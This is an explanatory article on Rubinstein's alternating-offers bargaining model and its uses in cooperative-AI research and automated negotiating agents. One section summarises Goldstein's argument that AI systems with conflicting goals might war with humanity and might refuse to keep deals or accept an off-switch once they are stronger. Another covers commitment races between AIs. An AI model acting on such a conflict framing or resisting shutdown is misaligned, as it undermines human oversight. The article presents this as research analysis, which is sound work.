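# Rubinstein's Alternating-Offers Bargaining Model Applied to Negotiating AI Agents

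## What is the alternating-offers model, and why does patience decide the split?

In game theory, the alternating-offers model describes how two parties divide something that loses value while they bargain. One party proposes a division, the other accepts or makes a counteroffer, and they take turns until someone accepts. The economist Ingolf Ståhl worked out versions with a fixed last round in 1972. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, solved the version with no last round, and economists usually name the whole family of models after Rubinstein. Computer scientists have since applied the model to negotiating software, lately including LLM agents, which are large language models that make and answer offers according to instructions in a prompt.

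Two players can share 100 points if they agree on how to divide them, and get nothing if they never agree. Neither is worse off under any split than with no deal, so the size of the prize does not determine how they divide it. For years economists tended to attribute the split to "bargaining ability", as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. Even von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded game theory, thought the outcome depended on psychological traits outside their model.

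Ståhl and Rubinstein replaced bargaining ability with a rule about whose turn it is and a loss from waiting. The turn-taking rule alone is the alternating-offers protocol. Adding players with preferences about shares and delay makes it the alternating-offers game. The loss from waiting is usually written as a discount factor, δ, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the fraction of its value a payoff keeps if it comes one round later. A player with a δ of 0.9 values 100 points next round at 90 points now, and 100 points two rounds away at 81. A higher δ means more patience. When a representative bargains for a person or firm, the discount factor it is instructed to use is its strategic patience. Economic patience is how much the person or firm actually loses from delay, and the two may differ.

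The horizon is the number of rounds, which may be finite or infinite. Both players know the horizon and each other's δ. If they didn't, they would be bargaining under incomplete information, and much of what follows would not hold. The basic model also rules out commitment, which is a binding restriction on one's own later choices that the other side can learn about.

A solution to the model is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is a best reply to the other's from every point the game could reach, including points the players never do reach. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) uses an ultimatum game over two indivisible units as an example. Player 1 proposes a split, player 2 accepts or rejects it, and both get nothing if player 2 rejects. Suppose player 2 plans to reject anything less than both units, and player 1 offers both. This is a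 Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing plans alone. It isn't subgame perfect, because if player 1 offered one unit each, player 2 would do better to accept. When the players are instead dividing a perfectly divisible pie, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the ultimatum game gives player 1 everything, because player 2 would accept any positive share and player 1 could always offer a smaller one.

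### Working back from a deadline

Ståhl's method for longer games is backward induction, which solves the last stage first and then uses that answer to solve the stage before it. For example, in a three-stage game over 100 points, player 1 proposes at stages 1 and 3 and has a δ of 0.6, while player 2 proposes at stage 2 and has a δ of 0.4.

At stage 3, player 1 is in an ultimatum game and would take all 100 points. At stage 2, player 1 can therefore reject an offer and expect 100 points one round later, worth 60 now. That 60 is player 1's continuation value, the amount a player expects to get by rejecting the current offer and playing on. Player 2 has to match it, so player 2 offers 60 and keeps 40. At stage 1, player 2's continuation value is those 40 points one round later, or 0.4 × 40 = 16. Player 1 offers 16, player 2 accepts, and player 1 keeps 84. The game ends before the later stages,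 but what would happen in them determines the split.

The split here depends a good deal on the deadline. If the game has only two stages, player 2 makes the last offer and player 1 keeps only 60. Player 1 keeps 74.4 with four stages, 80.2 with five, and 77.9 with six. If player 1 keeps x in a game of a given length, they keep 60 + 0.24x when the game is two stages longer. As more stages are added, player 1's share converges to 78.9, alternating above and below it.

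Ståhl considered games without a last round, but Binmore and colleagues explain that the players' preferences in those games changed over time so that, at some critical period, one player would rather yield than continue, whatever might come after. Ståhl could work backwards from that period, but Rubinstein's game has no such period.

### Removing the deadline

With an infinite horizon, there is no last round from which to start the induction. But the game ahead is the same every time a given player is about to propose, so it is reasonable to look for an equilibrium in which each player always makes the same proposal. In *ECO2030*, a graduate lecture, Osborne (2018) derives this equilibrium from two conditions.

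Let the pie have size 1. Write x for player 1's share when player 1 proposes, and y for player 1's share when player 2 proposes. A proposer has no reason to offer more than the other side's continuation value, and an offer below it fails. Each offer therefore leaves its recipient indifferent between accepting and waiting one round to propose:

y = δ1x  
1 − x = δ2(1 − y)

Putting the top line into the bottom one gives 1 − x = δ2(1 − δ1x), and hence

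x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).

Neither player can gain by departing from these offers. If player 1 offers more than 1 − x, player 2 accepts and player 1 keeps less than x. If player 1 offers less, player 2 refuses and counters with y, which is worth δ1y, or δ1²x, to player 1. That is less than the x player 1 would have kept by offering 1 − x.

| δ of player 1, who opens | δ of player 2 | Player 1's share | Player 2's share |
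|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.357 | 0.643 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.789 | 0.211 |

The bottom row is the three-stage example with the deadline taken away: player 1 gets 78.9 points instead of 84.

So the game has one equilibrium of a simple kind. Rubinstein proved that it has no other, even when players can reward or punish what happened earlier. His proof is hard to follow because, as Rasmusen (2001) notes, it covers a general class of bargaining costs. It assumes only that players prefer more to less and sooner to later, that their trade-offs between money and time stay the same from one date to the next and change smoothly, and that players need more compensation to wait for a larger share. Avner Shaked and John Sutton later found a much shorter argument, which for ordinary discounting goes as follows.

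Suppose there might be many equilibria. Let M1 and m1 be the highest and lowest payoffs that player 1 could get in any of them when proposing (strictly, the bounds on those payoffs), and let M2 and m2 be the same for player 2 when player 2 proposes. A player 2 who refuses an offer can hope for at most M2 one round later, so player 2 must accept anything above δ2M2. Player 1 can therefore always secure almost 1 − δ2M2, which means

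m1 ≥ 1 − δ2M2.

Now let player 2 propose. Player 1 can refuse and get at least m1 a round later, so player 1 never ends up with less than δ1m1, and player 2 never with more than the remainder. Delay cannot help player 2 here, since it only shrinks what there is to share. So

M2 ≤ 1 − δ1m1.

Together these give m1 ≥ 1 − δ2(1 − δ1m1), which rearranges to m1 ≥ (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2). The same argument with "highest" and "lowest" exchanged gives M1 ≤ (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2). Since the lowest payoff, m1, can't exceed the highest, M1, both must equal this value, which is therefore player 1's only possible payoff. A refusal would leave player 1 with less, so the players must agree immediately.

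The proof assumes that a proposer can always ask for slightly more, by an amount so small that the other side would rather accept than wait. Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989), in *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit*, drop this assumption. If the smallest coin is worth more than what a player loses by waiting one round, nobody can make a small enough extra demand, and many different splits become stable. In their example, two players divide $50,000 in whole cents, with 10% annual interest and one minute per round, and every division is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome. Some equilibria involve long delays. They call Rubinstein's model an unbalanced idealisation because it counts one negligible amount (a minute's interest) and ignores another (the cent).

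The model's prediction is less precise when the pie can be divided only into whole units. If both players have the same discount factor δ, the gap between a proposer's best and worst equilibrium payoffs is at most about the smallest unit divided by 1 − δ. With 100 whole points and a δ of 0.9, that is about 10 points, so the prediction is less precise but still informative. At a δ of 0.999, the model no longer predicts a particular split. Adding a third player who must also agree weakens the prediction further. Shaked showed that with three players and a common δ of at least one half, any division can be an equilibrium, even if the pie is perfectly divisible.

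### Patience, and who goes first

Nobody waits in equilibrium, but patience still strongly affects the split because a player who refuses an offer can threaten only delay. A player who loses little by waiting will turn down offers that a less patient player would accept. Both players know this, so the first proposer allows for it in the opening offer. In the table, lowering player 2's δ from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces player 2's share by about 19% of the whole pie.

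The model makes three testable predictions: players agree in the first round; the more patient side gets more, other things equal; and the player who makes the first offer gets an extra share, called the first-mover advantage. Two players with the same δ split the pie 1/(1 + δ) to δ/(1 + δ), with the larger share always going to the opener. A player with a δ of 0.8 facing one with 0.9 gets 0.357 of the pie by opening and 0.286 by answering, so the less patient player gets the smaller share even when going first.

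The opener's extra share depends on how long a round lasts, since it comes from the other side's loss in waiting for a turn. Let a round last a time Δ and let the players discount at continuous rates r1 and r2, so that δ1 = e^(−r1Δ) and δ2 = e^(−r2Δ). For small Δ, 1 − δ2 is close to r2Δ and 1 − δ1δ2 is close to (r1 + r2)Δ. The Δs cancel, and player 1's share tends to

r2/(r1 + r2).

That expression does not depend on who makes the first offer. A player with a δ of 0.9 facing one with a δ of 0.8 gets a share of 0.714 when making the first offer and 0.643 when responding to it. If each round is half as long, the shares are 0.697 and 0.661, and as the round length approaches zero, both approach 0.679. Relative patience still has its full effect however quickly the players exchange offers, and in the limit a player who discounts at half the other's rate gets two thirds.

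These smooth results depend on discounting, where waiting reduces the value of a player's share by a proportion. Rubinstein also solved a variant in which each round costs each player a fixed amount, c1 or c2, however large the share. If c1 is smaller than c2, player 1, the opener, gets the entire pie. If c1 is larger, player 1 gets only c2. With costs of 0.01 and 0.02 per round, the opener therefore takes everything if its own cost is 0.01, but only 0.01 of the pie if its own cost is 0.02. The split is this extreme because the two indifference conditions would now require x − y to equal both c1 and c2, which is impossible when the costs differ, so the player with the lower cost can keep raising its demand until it claims the whole pie when it proposes. If the costs are equal, there are many equilibria, and some of them involve delay when the common cost is a third of the pie or less.

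### The link to Nash's solution

John Nash gave an earlier answer to the division problem in 1950. He asked what properties a reasonable agreement should have, without modelling the bargaining procedure. His answer, the Nash bargaining solution, is the division that maximises the product of the players' gains from agreement, (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2). Here u1 and u2 are the players' payoffs from the agreement, and d1 and d2 are their payoffs if they never agree, known as the disagreement point.

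In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared bargainers who settle because they dislike waiting with bargainers who settle because they fear that talks will collapse. In each case the alternating-offers game has a unique equilibrium, which approaches a Nash bargaining solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible.

The collapse version shows the mechanism best. Players do not mind waiting, but after each refusal there is a probability p that talks end for good, leaving them with breakdown payoffs b1 and b2. Let (u1, u2) be the payoffs from player 1's equilibrium offer and (v1, v2) those from player 2's. Indifference now means

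v1 − b1 = (1 − p)(u1 − b1)  
u2 − b2 = (1 − p)(v2 − b2).

Multiplying the left side of each line by the right side of the other and cancelling 1 − p gives (u1 − b1)(u2 − b2) = (v1 − b1)(v2 − b2), so both offers have the same Nash product. The offers lie on either side of the point where that product is largest, and they converge to it as p goes to zero.

If each player's utility equals their share, this gives each one their breakdown payoff plus half of whatever is left. For example, breakdown payoffs of 0.2 and 0 lead to shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Risk aversion also changes the shares. If player 1's utility is the square root of their share, player 2's utility equals their share, and breakdown leaves both with nothing, player 1 gets only a third. In the time-based version, the utilities in the product describe attitudes to delay rather than risk.

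So what to put in the formula depends on why the players settle. If they settle because they are impatient, the disagreement point is what they receive while the dispute continues. In a wage negotiation during a strike, that is each side's income during the strike. If they settle because they fear the talks will collapse, it is what they would have after a collapse. When both reasons apply and collapse arrives at rate λ, Binmore and colleagues, in their 1989 survey, set player i's disagreement payoff at λbi/(λ + ri) and give that player's gain an exponent of 1/(λ + ri) in the product. With λ at zero and a pie of fixed size, player 1's share is r2/(r1 + r2). As λ grows large relative to the discount rates, the exponents become nearly equal and patience stops affecting the split.

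Rubinstein's split also depends on what "collapse" means. In *Reinterpreting the meaning of breakdown*, Vidal-Puga (2005) lets a breakdown turn the last offer into a final one, which the other side may still accept, so a greedy offer could become the deal. Under Vidal-Puga's conditions, with a common δ of 0.9, Rubinstein's split remains the only equilibrium if the chance of such a breakdown is below about 17% per round. Above about 34%, both players always demand the whole pie and wait for the breakdown.

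Away from the limit, Nash's and Rubinstein's answers differ because Rubinstein's includes the opener's advantage. In *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration*, Yildiz describes a game with a short deadline that gives exactly Rubinstein's split. Each side makes one offer, and if neither accepts the other's, an arbitrator must pick the offer with the larger Nash product. When the players are dividing a fixed sum, that is the offer nearer to half. If the opener asks for too much, the other player can make an offer that is only slightly fairer, and the arbitrator will pick it. So when both players have discount factor δ, the opener asks for 1/(1 + δ) of the sum, and the other accepts. An ordinary short deadline, like the one in the three-stage example, favours one side.

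### Walking away

An outside option is what a player can get by leaving the negotiation for good, such as another job or a sale to another buyer. It is a mistake to treat it as the disagreement point in the alternating-offers game, though models of wage bargaining have often done so.

If both players have a δ of 0.9, the responder expects 0.474. Giving the responder the option to leave for a payoff of 0.3 after refusing an offer doesn't change the split, because threatening to leave for 0.3 when staying brings 0.474 is another bluff, which subgame perfection rules out. If the option is worth 0.6 instead, the threat is credible, so the opener offers exactly 0.6 and keeps 0.4, and the responder stays. In Osborne's statement of the result, the option matters only if it is worth more than the equilibrium share the player would get without it, in which case the player receives exactly the option's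 value.

The same 0.3 raises the responder's share if it is a breakdown payoff, which the responder cannot choose to take but might be forced to accept. Splitting the difference then gives the responder 0.3 plus half of the remaining 0.7, or 0.65, up from 0.5 with nothing to fall back on. As an outside option, the 0.3 would add nothing, so anyone applying the model has to decide which of these a given alternative is. In this example, the choice changes the responder's share by 15% of the pie.

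The outcome also depends on when a player can leave. In the version above, a player can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve the terms. Binmore and colleagues regard this as the essence of face-to-face bargaining. Shaked also studied quick telephone deals, in which a player can hang up as soon as the other side refuses. The game then has several equilibria, which differ in whether the other side believes a proposer who says an offer is final.

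## Why might rational agents fail to agree, and what does cooperative-AI research add?

In the basic alternating-offers game the players agree at once, so it cannot explain strikes, lawsuits or wars. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) explain in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* that long disputes are puzzling because the parties would have done better to settle on the same terms at the start. Delay, breakdown and conflict of this kind are bargaining failures, which leave both sides worse off than an agreement they could have reached. Rational players can fail in this way when one of the basic game's assumptions doesn't hold. Economists have paid most attention to the assumption that the players know each other's preferences.

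### Proving patience by waiting

Suppose player 1 has a δ of 0.9 and player 2 has a δ of either 0.9 or 0.5. If player 1 knew which, the basic model would give player 2 a share of 0.474 for a δ of 0.9, or 0.091 for a δ of 0.5. If player 1 doesn't know, it might offer 0.091 and treat a refusal as proof that player 2 is patient. But then the impatient type would refuse too, because player 2 makes the next offer and can keep 0.526 if it seems patient. Getting 0.526 a round later is worth 0.263 now to the impatient type, far more than the 0.091 offered.

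If player 1 treats refusal as proof of patience, the impatient type accepts only offers of at least 0.263. The patient type refuses 0.263 because it can get 0.526 a round later, which is worth 0.474 to it now. Player 1 could instead offer 0.474 immediately, which both types would accept. The lower offer is better for player 1 if the chance of facing the impatient type is above about 32%. At 50%, player 1 expects 0.582 from the lower offer and 0.526 from the higher one. The lower offer then delays agreement by a round half the time, although both players would have preferred the same terms a round earlier.

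These numbers depend on what player 1 concludes from a refusal. The usual equilibrium concept lets player 1 draw almost any conclusion from an unexpected move, for example that an odd counteroffer proves weakness. As Ausubel and colleagues explain, fear of such conclusions can sustain many outcomes. Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, studied alternating offers with two possible types of player 2 and narrowed the set of equilibria. Typically only one remains, and it depends on how likely player 1 initially thinks each type is.

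In Chatterjee and Samuelson's (1987) *Bargaining With Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, both players have private information and are unsure how much they can gain by trading. This model also has a generically unique equilibrium. A player whose relative bargaining strength rises is still more likely to capture the gains, but agreement may not be immediate.

### Falling prices and the Coase conjecture

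Uncertainty about patience need not make bargaining inefficient, because a buyer and a seller who know each other's valuations can trade at a price in between without finding out who is more patient. But in 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if the two sides' valuations are private and independent, and neither side can be sure that a profitable trade exists, no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can complete every worthwhile trade. Ausubel and colleagues show that the result also covers bargaining over time when both sides discount at the same rate, so alternating offers cannot avoid the problem.

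The loss comes from the incentive to misstate one's valuation. If each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best possible procedure completes a trade only when the gain exceeds 0.25 and captures 84% of the possible gains. The two sides can reach that figure by naming prices at the same time and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the item at 0.4 then asks for 0.517, a buyer who values it at 0.6 bids 0.483, and they lose a trade worth 0.2.

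This procedure requires both sides to walk away even when they can tell that a trade would benefit them both. A seller who can't commit to that will come back with a lower price. Suppose the item costs the seller nothing, the buyer values it at 100 or 40 with equal probability, both have a δ of 0.9, and only the seller makes offers. Once only the low-value buyer remains, the seller will charge 40. A high-value buyer who waits for that price gains 60 a round later, worth 54 now, so they will pay at most 46 today. The seller therefore asks for 46, then 40 if the buyer refuses, and expects to earn 41. A seller who could commit to charging 100 forever would expect to earn 50.

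Quicker offers weaken the seller further. With a δ of 0.99, the opening price is 40.6 and the seller expects 40.1. This is an instance of the Coase conjecture that, as the loss from waiting between offers approaches zero, a seller who cannot commit to a price loses nearly all ability to hold out for a high one, and trade happens almost at once. The seller is competing with their own "future selves", according to lecture slides that MIT OpenCourseWare published in 2024.

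Hidden information on one side therefore doesn't guarantee a long delay, especially between agents that can exchange offers quickly. The conjecture is less reliable when the informed side can also make offers, because there are again many equilibria that depend on beliefs about unexpected moves. If neither side knows whether a trade is worthwhile, the loss identified by Myerson and Satterthwaite remains no matter how quickly the agents exchange offers.

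### Dealing with each other during the dispute

Delay is possible even when the players know everything about each other. In Rubinstein's basic game, nothing happens between a refusal and the next offer, but two firms discussing a merger still compete in the meantime, and a union without a new contract still decides whether to strike. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) extends the game so that players bargain over a surplus of 1 per period and, after each refusal, play a separate game that determines their payoffs for that period.

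In one example, the separate game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 0.4 if they cooperate and nothing if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 0.6 and the other player loses 0.2. If both always defect during the dispute, Rubinstein's split follows. But if the players are patient enough, there is another equilibrium that is better for player 2. Whenever player 2 refuses an offer, player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects, and player 2's next offer compensates player 1 for the lost 0.2. Refusing now brings player 2 a net 0.4 for the period, so player 1 must open with a better offer. With a common δ of 0.9, player 1's share falls from 0.526 to 0.316. If player 2 ever withholds the compensation, both players return to Rubinstein's split, which is worse for player 2.

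When there are several equilibria, the players can use them to punish each other for settling early, so both wait because each expects bad terms if it settles first. Whether this is possible depends on the payoffs during the dispute. In Busch and Wen's other example, a lone defector gets 0.9 and the other player loses 1.1. Player 2 would have to give up 1.1 in compensation to gain 0.9, so the arrangement fails, and the only equilibrium is immediate agreement on Rubinstein's split.

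### Locking in a demand

Negotiators can also try to get more by making themselves unable to accept less. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, quote the economist Thomas Schelling on union officials who stir up their members until the officials cannot settle for less than $2 even if they want to.

Miettinen and Perea add such commitments to the Ståhl–Rubinstein game. Before each round, both players can set, at a small cost, a minimum share that binds them for that round only. The opener doesn't need a commitment because it already chooses the proposal. The responder can claim everything except what the opener would get by waiting, and the opener concedes. The players still agree immediately, but as the commitment cost approaches zero and the number of rounds grows, their shares approach the reverse of those in the game without commitments. In the limit,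 with a common δ of 0.9, the opener gets 0.474 and the responder 0.526.

Lasting commitments are more dangerous. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its agenda on safe Pareto improvements. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before learning of the other's. No division can satisfy both demands, so they lose the whole surplus.

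Each agent has a reason to risk committing. Suppose they would split 100 points evenly if neither committed, a lone committer would get 60 and leave the other 40, and both would get nothing if both committed. An agent expects more points from committing if it thinks the chance of the other committing is below 20%. If both agents think this, both commit and get nothing.

A natural remedy is a demand that stops binding the agent if it conflicts with the other side's. But as the Center points out, others have reason to make high demands of an agent known to back down, so it may prefer to stay bound by its demand.

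### Bargaining models in cooperative-AI research

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems with different goals can reach outcomes that are good for all of them. The research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) takes its account of conflict from the political scientist James Fearon's work on war rather than from alternating offers. Fearon argued that rational states may fight because they cannot trust each other to keep a settlement, have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or cannot divide what they are fighting over.

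Clifton thinks indivisibility is less of a problem than trust or private information. Suppose two countries dispute an indivisible territory worth 100, one has a 70% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 20. War is worth 50 to the stronger country and 10 to the weaker. If they instead use a simulator they both trust to pick the winner at the same odds, the stronger country can expect 70 and the weaker 30.

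Software might help with both, because agents could read each other's code. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the simplest case, a program that plays a one-off prisoner's dilemma by cooperating if the other program is an exact copy and defecting otherwise. If both sides submit it, neither can gain by switching to another program. But any difference in the code leads to defection, so researchers have looked for more robust programs. One cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. The 1% keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

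*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to private information. In its example, country 1 makes a single offer to divide a territory without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong country 2 goes to war. Country 2 could admit inspectors, but they would also find a weak point that country 1 could attack. A conditional disclosure program solves this by revealing the information only to a program that has committed to the peaceful outcome.

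They prove that, with such programs, an outcome can be an equilibrium if it is feasible and gives every player at least what they could still expect if the others tried to punish them. The outcomes that meet these conditions include efficient ones, but also many that are wasteful or lopsided. So the theorem shows that efficient agreement is possible, but unlike Rubinstein's model, it doesn't predict who gets what. The war example is an ultimatum game, and the general framework has no alternating offers.

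*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) also builds on programs that respond to each other. Two AIs first decide which commitments to make, when to make them, and what to learn about the other's commitments. Once each knows the other's program, they exchange demands. If the demands are compatible, they split the resource. Otherwise each follows its fallback plan, which may be conflict. The model leaves out private information, but the agents can still clash because it doesn't assume that they predict each other correctly. It also has no discount factors, so patience doesn't affect the split.

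### Making failure cheaper

Agents that make clashing demands might still agree in advance on how to handle a clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study a version for programs that read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants choose a meeting time for the people they represent. Slot 1 is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to both. If each assistant expects the other to give way, each insists on the slot its own person prefers, and no meeting takes place. A renegotiation program makes the same demand but adds a clause under which both programs switch to slot 3 if the demands clash and the other program has a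 matching clause.

Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate, and that this guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. That lowest payoff is 1 in the meeting example. It is zero when two sides are dividing a fixed pie, because giving everything to the other side is also efficient. The guarantee therefore doesn't help two agents that have each demanded 60% and get zero if they fail to agree. It does help when failing to agree is worse than giving the other side everything. If each agent also lost 30 points when they failed to agree, renegotiation would save them those 30 points.

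The Center's agenda builds on these program games and includes other methods. Agents could commit to accept the result of a simulated war, or an agent could give its successor a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the agent really cares about. The parties keep their original demands and don't need to agree on a fair split.

An agent may demand more if it expects conflict to do little harm, much as an insured driver may take more risks. A counterpart therefore has reason to join an arrangement that makes conflict less harmful only if joining would not raise the agent's demands. To check this, the counterpart has to know what the agent would have demanded in a situation that never arose, which is harder than reading its actual demand. The parties may also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem.

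### Conflict between humans and AI

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that such a war is relatively likely if AI systems gain human-level power and have goals that conflict with people's. Goldstein uses Fearon's model, which has no alternating offers and covers only whether both sides would prefer some deal to war. Suppose the two sides are disputing resources worth 1, each has an even chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of the total. War is then worth 0.4 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.4.

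If both sides are too optimistic about winning a war, no deal is acceptable to both. Goldstein expects this to be a particular danger with AI because benchmark scores are weak evidence of who would win, there is no earlier human–AI war to learn from, and many people may refuse to see AI as a serious opponent. But the disagreement must be large. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the two sides' estimates of the same side's chance of winning must differ by more than 25 percentage points to rule out every deal. If both know that war would destroy half or more, no disagreement about the odds is large enough. Private information could still lead to such a war if one side gambled on a low offer, as country 1 does in Di Giovanni and Clifton's example.

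Goldstein's argument about shifting power is harder to answer, because it holds even if both sides agree about everything. Suppose the resources at stake now are worth 1 and those at stake later are worth 4, and a war now would destroy a fifth of the total and give the rest to the winner. With an even chance of winning, humans expect 2 from fighting now. If they wait until their chance has fallen to 10%, the AI side needs to leave them later resources worth only 0.32, which is what they would expect from fighting then. Even if they also receive everything at stake now, their total is only 1.32. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans slightly more than 2, but the AI side cannot commit to keeping it once it is stronger. Some deals would themselves shift power, such as an agreement on whether AI systems may improve themselves or must accept an off-switch.

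### When readable code helps, and when it starts a race

Conditional commitments could address both causes. An AI might prove its strength without exposing its weak points, or bind its successors to a deal it made when it was weaker. Di Giovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency this requires. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, where an independently trained agent could not read them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises a similar concern about requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code. Revealing code can also expose the private information it contains. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other in a sealed box, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything forbidden.

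Humans have no source code to show, so this answer to Goldstein works better for conflict between AI systems. One-sided verification could still help with shifting power, because in that case the AI is the side that needs to bind itself.

The same abilities can also cause conflict. A binding demand influences another agent only if that agent learns of it before making its own, so each agent wants to commit first. Clifton compares these commitment races to the game of Chicken, in which each driver wants to be the first to throw out the steering wheel. Transparency can help, because a closely watched country will find it hard to build a doomsday device in secret, but it can also hurt, because a driver has more reason to throw out the wheel when others can see it happen.

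The risk of committing early depends on what an agent commits to. A promise to cooperate only if the other side does is fairly safe, because it doesn't bind the agent to cooperate with one that refuses. A fixed demand for 60% is riskier, especially if the other side takes time to verify it. Instant verification would let the slower agent see the demand and settle for 40%, but rewarding the faster agent gives both a stronger reason to commit quickly. DiGiovanni describes an agent that stops receiving information about its rival's commitments until it is ready to make its own, so that the rival gains nothing by going first. If the rival does the same, each can commit to demanding 60% without knowing that the other has too.

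## What happens when negotiating software is built on the model?

In the early 1990s, computer scientists began using the alternating-offers game to have programs divide tasks and resources among themselves. Critics objected that negotiating takes time the programs could spend on the work itself. Kraus, Wilkenfeld and Zlotkin (1995), in *Multiagent negotiation under time constraints*, used equilibrium analysis to design agents that agree without delay. Their model covers complete and incomplete information, and some agents gain as time passes while others lose.

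A forerunner of that work, Kraus and Wilkenfeld's *The Function of Time in Cooperative Negotiations* (1991), has a simple example in which one agent owns the paint, another owns the brush, and they must agree on how much of a wall each will paint. Both want to do as little as possible, so they are dividing the work each avoids. If the paint owner makes the first offer and has a δ of 0.9, and the brush owner has a δ of 0.8, the paint owner does 28.6% of the painting and avoids 71.4%, the share Rubinstein's model gives the first proposer.

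Kraus and Wilkenfeld also consider an agent that benefits from delay because it keeps using a shared resource until there is a deal. If the other agent can leave the negotiation, the two can still agree at once, on terms close to what the other agent would get by leaving.

Designers use the equilibrium as a rule for how their agents should bargain. If everyone knows that one agent will follow its equilibrium strategy, nobody can gain by building the other agent to depart from its own. The basic version of this argument assumes that the agents are rational, know each other's preferences, and can enforce agreements. One designer building both agents can meet these conditions, but two rival firms usually can't.

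### Conceding by the clock

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, dropped those assumptions. Their agents were meant to negotiate the price, timing and quality of services for British Telecom's departments and contractors. Such an agent doesn't know the other side's preferences, constraints or way of reasoning, or even whether a deal is possible. Faratin and colleagues concluded that it can't find an optimal offer, because it can't optimise an unknown function. They kept the turn-taking but replaced the equilibrium with rules of thumb.

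Their best-known rule makes concessions depend on time. A buyer's offer at time t is

offer = min + α(t)(max − min)  
α(t) = κ + (1 − κ)(t/T)^(1/β).

Here min and max are the ends of the buyer's acceptable price range, T is its deadline, κ sets the opening offer and β sets the shape of the concession. A seller uses 1 − α(t) in place of α(t). An agent concedes little until the deadline is near if β is below 1, and concedes early if β is above 1. An agent accepts an offer that is better for it than the counteroffer it was about to make.

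A buyer with a range of 100 to 200 and a κ of 0.1 opens at 110. Halfway to the deadline, it offers 132.50 if its β is 0.5, or 173.64 if its β is 2. If the buyer's β is 0.5 and the seller has the same range and κ but a β of 2, their offers cross at about 129, a little before halfway.

The tougher agent gets the better price, as the more patient player does in Rubinstein's game. But the designer chooses β, and the formula has no term for the opponent. Agents using the formula also normally concede gradually, whereas in Rubinstein's equilibrium a player whose offer is rejected repeats it at its next turn. Faratin and colleagues add other rules, which copy the opponent's concessions or respond to scarce resources, and let an agent take a weighted average of them. They say that theory alone can't show which of these behaviours will succeed, so they test individual rules by experiment.

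Some researchers continued to look for equilibria. *Multi-issue negotiation under time constraints* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2002) derived a unique equilibrium for bargaining over several issues with incomplete information, though its agreements sometimes leave possible gains unused.

### Competitions with hidden preferences

The International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which began in 2010, uses the alternating-offers protocol. In ANAC's Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026, agents can also walk away, and the number of rounds is fixed and known. Each agent knows its own utility function, which scores every possible deal, and its own reservation value, which is its payoff without a deal. It doesn't know its opponent's utility function or reservation value.

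Hidden preferences over several issues give agents a reason to mislead each other, and the 2026 league rewarded them for it. In the organisers' example, Anna and Bart divide apples, bananas and cherries. Bananas are Bart's favourite and Anna's least favourite. If Anna pretends that bananas are her favourite too, she can present giving them up as a sacrifice and keep all the apples and cherries. In an honest negotiation, she might have given up half the apples.

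An agent's score starts with its gain over its reservation value, divided by the largest gain it could have made. The two agents then split an extra point according to how accurately each has estimated the other's ranking of possible deals. If one agent's estimate has a rank correlation of 0.6 with the truth and the other's has zero, the first gets about 0.62 of the point and the second 0.38.

Two other leagues in 2026 used alternating offers in more complicated settings. In the Supply Chain Management League, described in ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026), agents run simulated factories and negotiate several purchases and sales at once, so the value of one deal depends on the others. In the Human-Agent Negotiation League, agents bargain with people and can send text with their offers. The organisers rank the agents on the utility they achieve and also evaluate how their human partners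 perceive them.

With these features, there is no simple Rubinstein share to compute. An agent's equilibrium offer depends on the opponent's continuation value, which the agent can't work out without knowing the opponent's utility function. When they negotiate over several issues, the agent also can't tell which deals would waste value. A theorist could assume probabilities for the opponent's possible preferences, as in the models of unknown patience, but the Automated Negotiation League's rules don't provide any.

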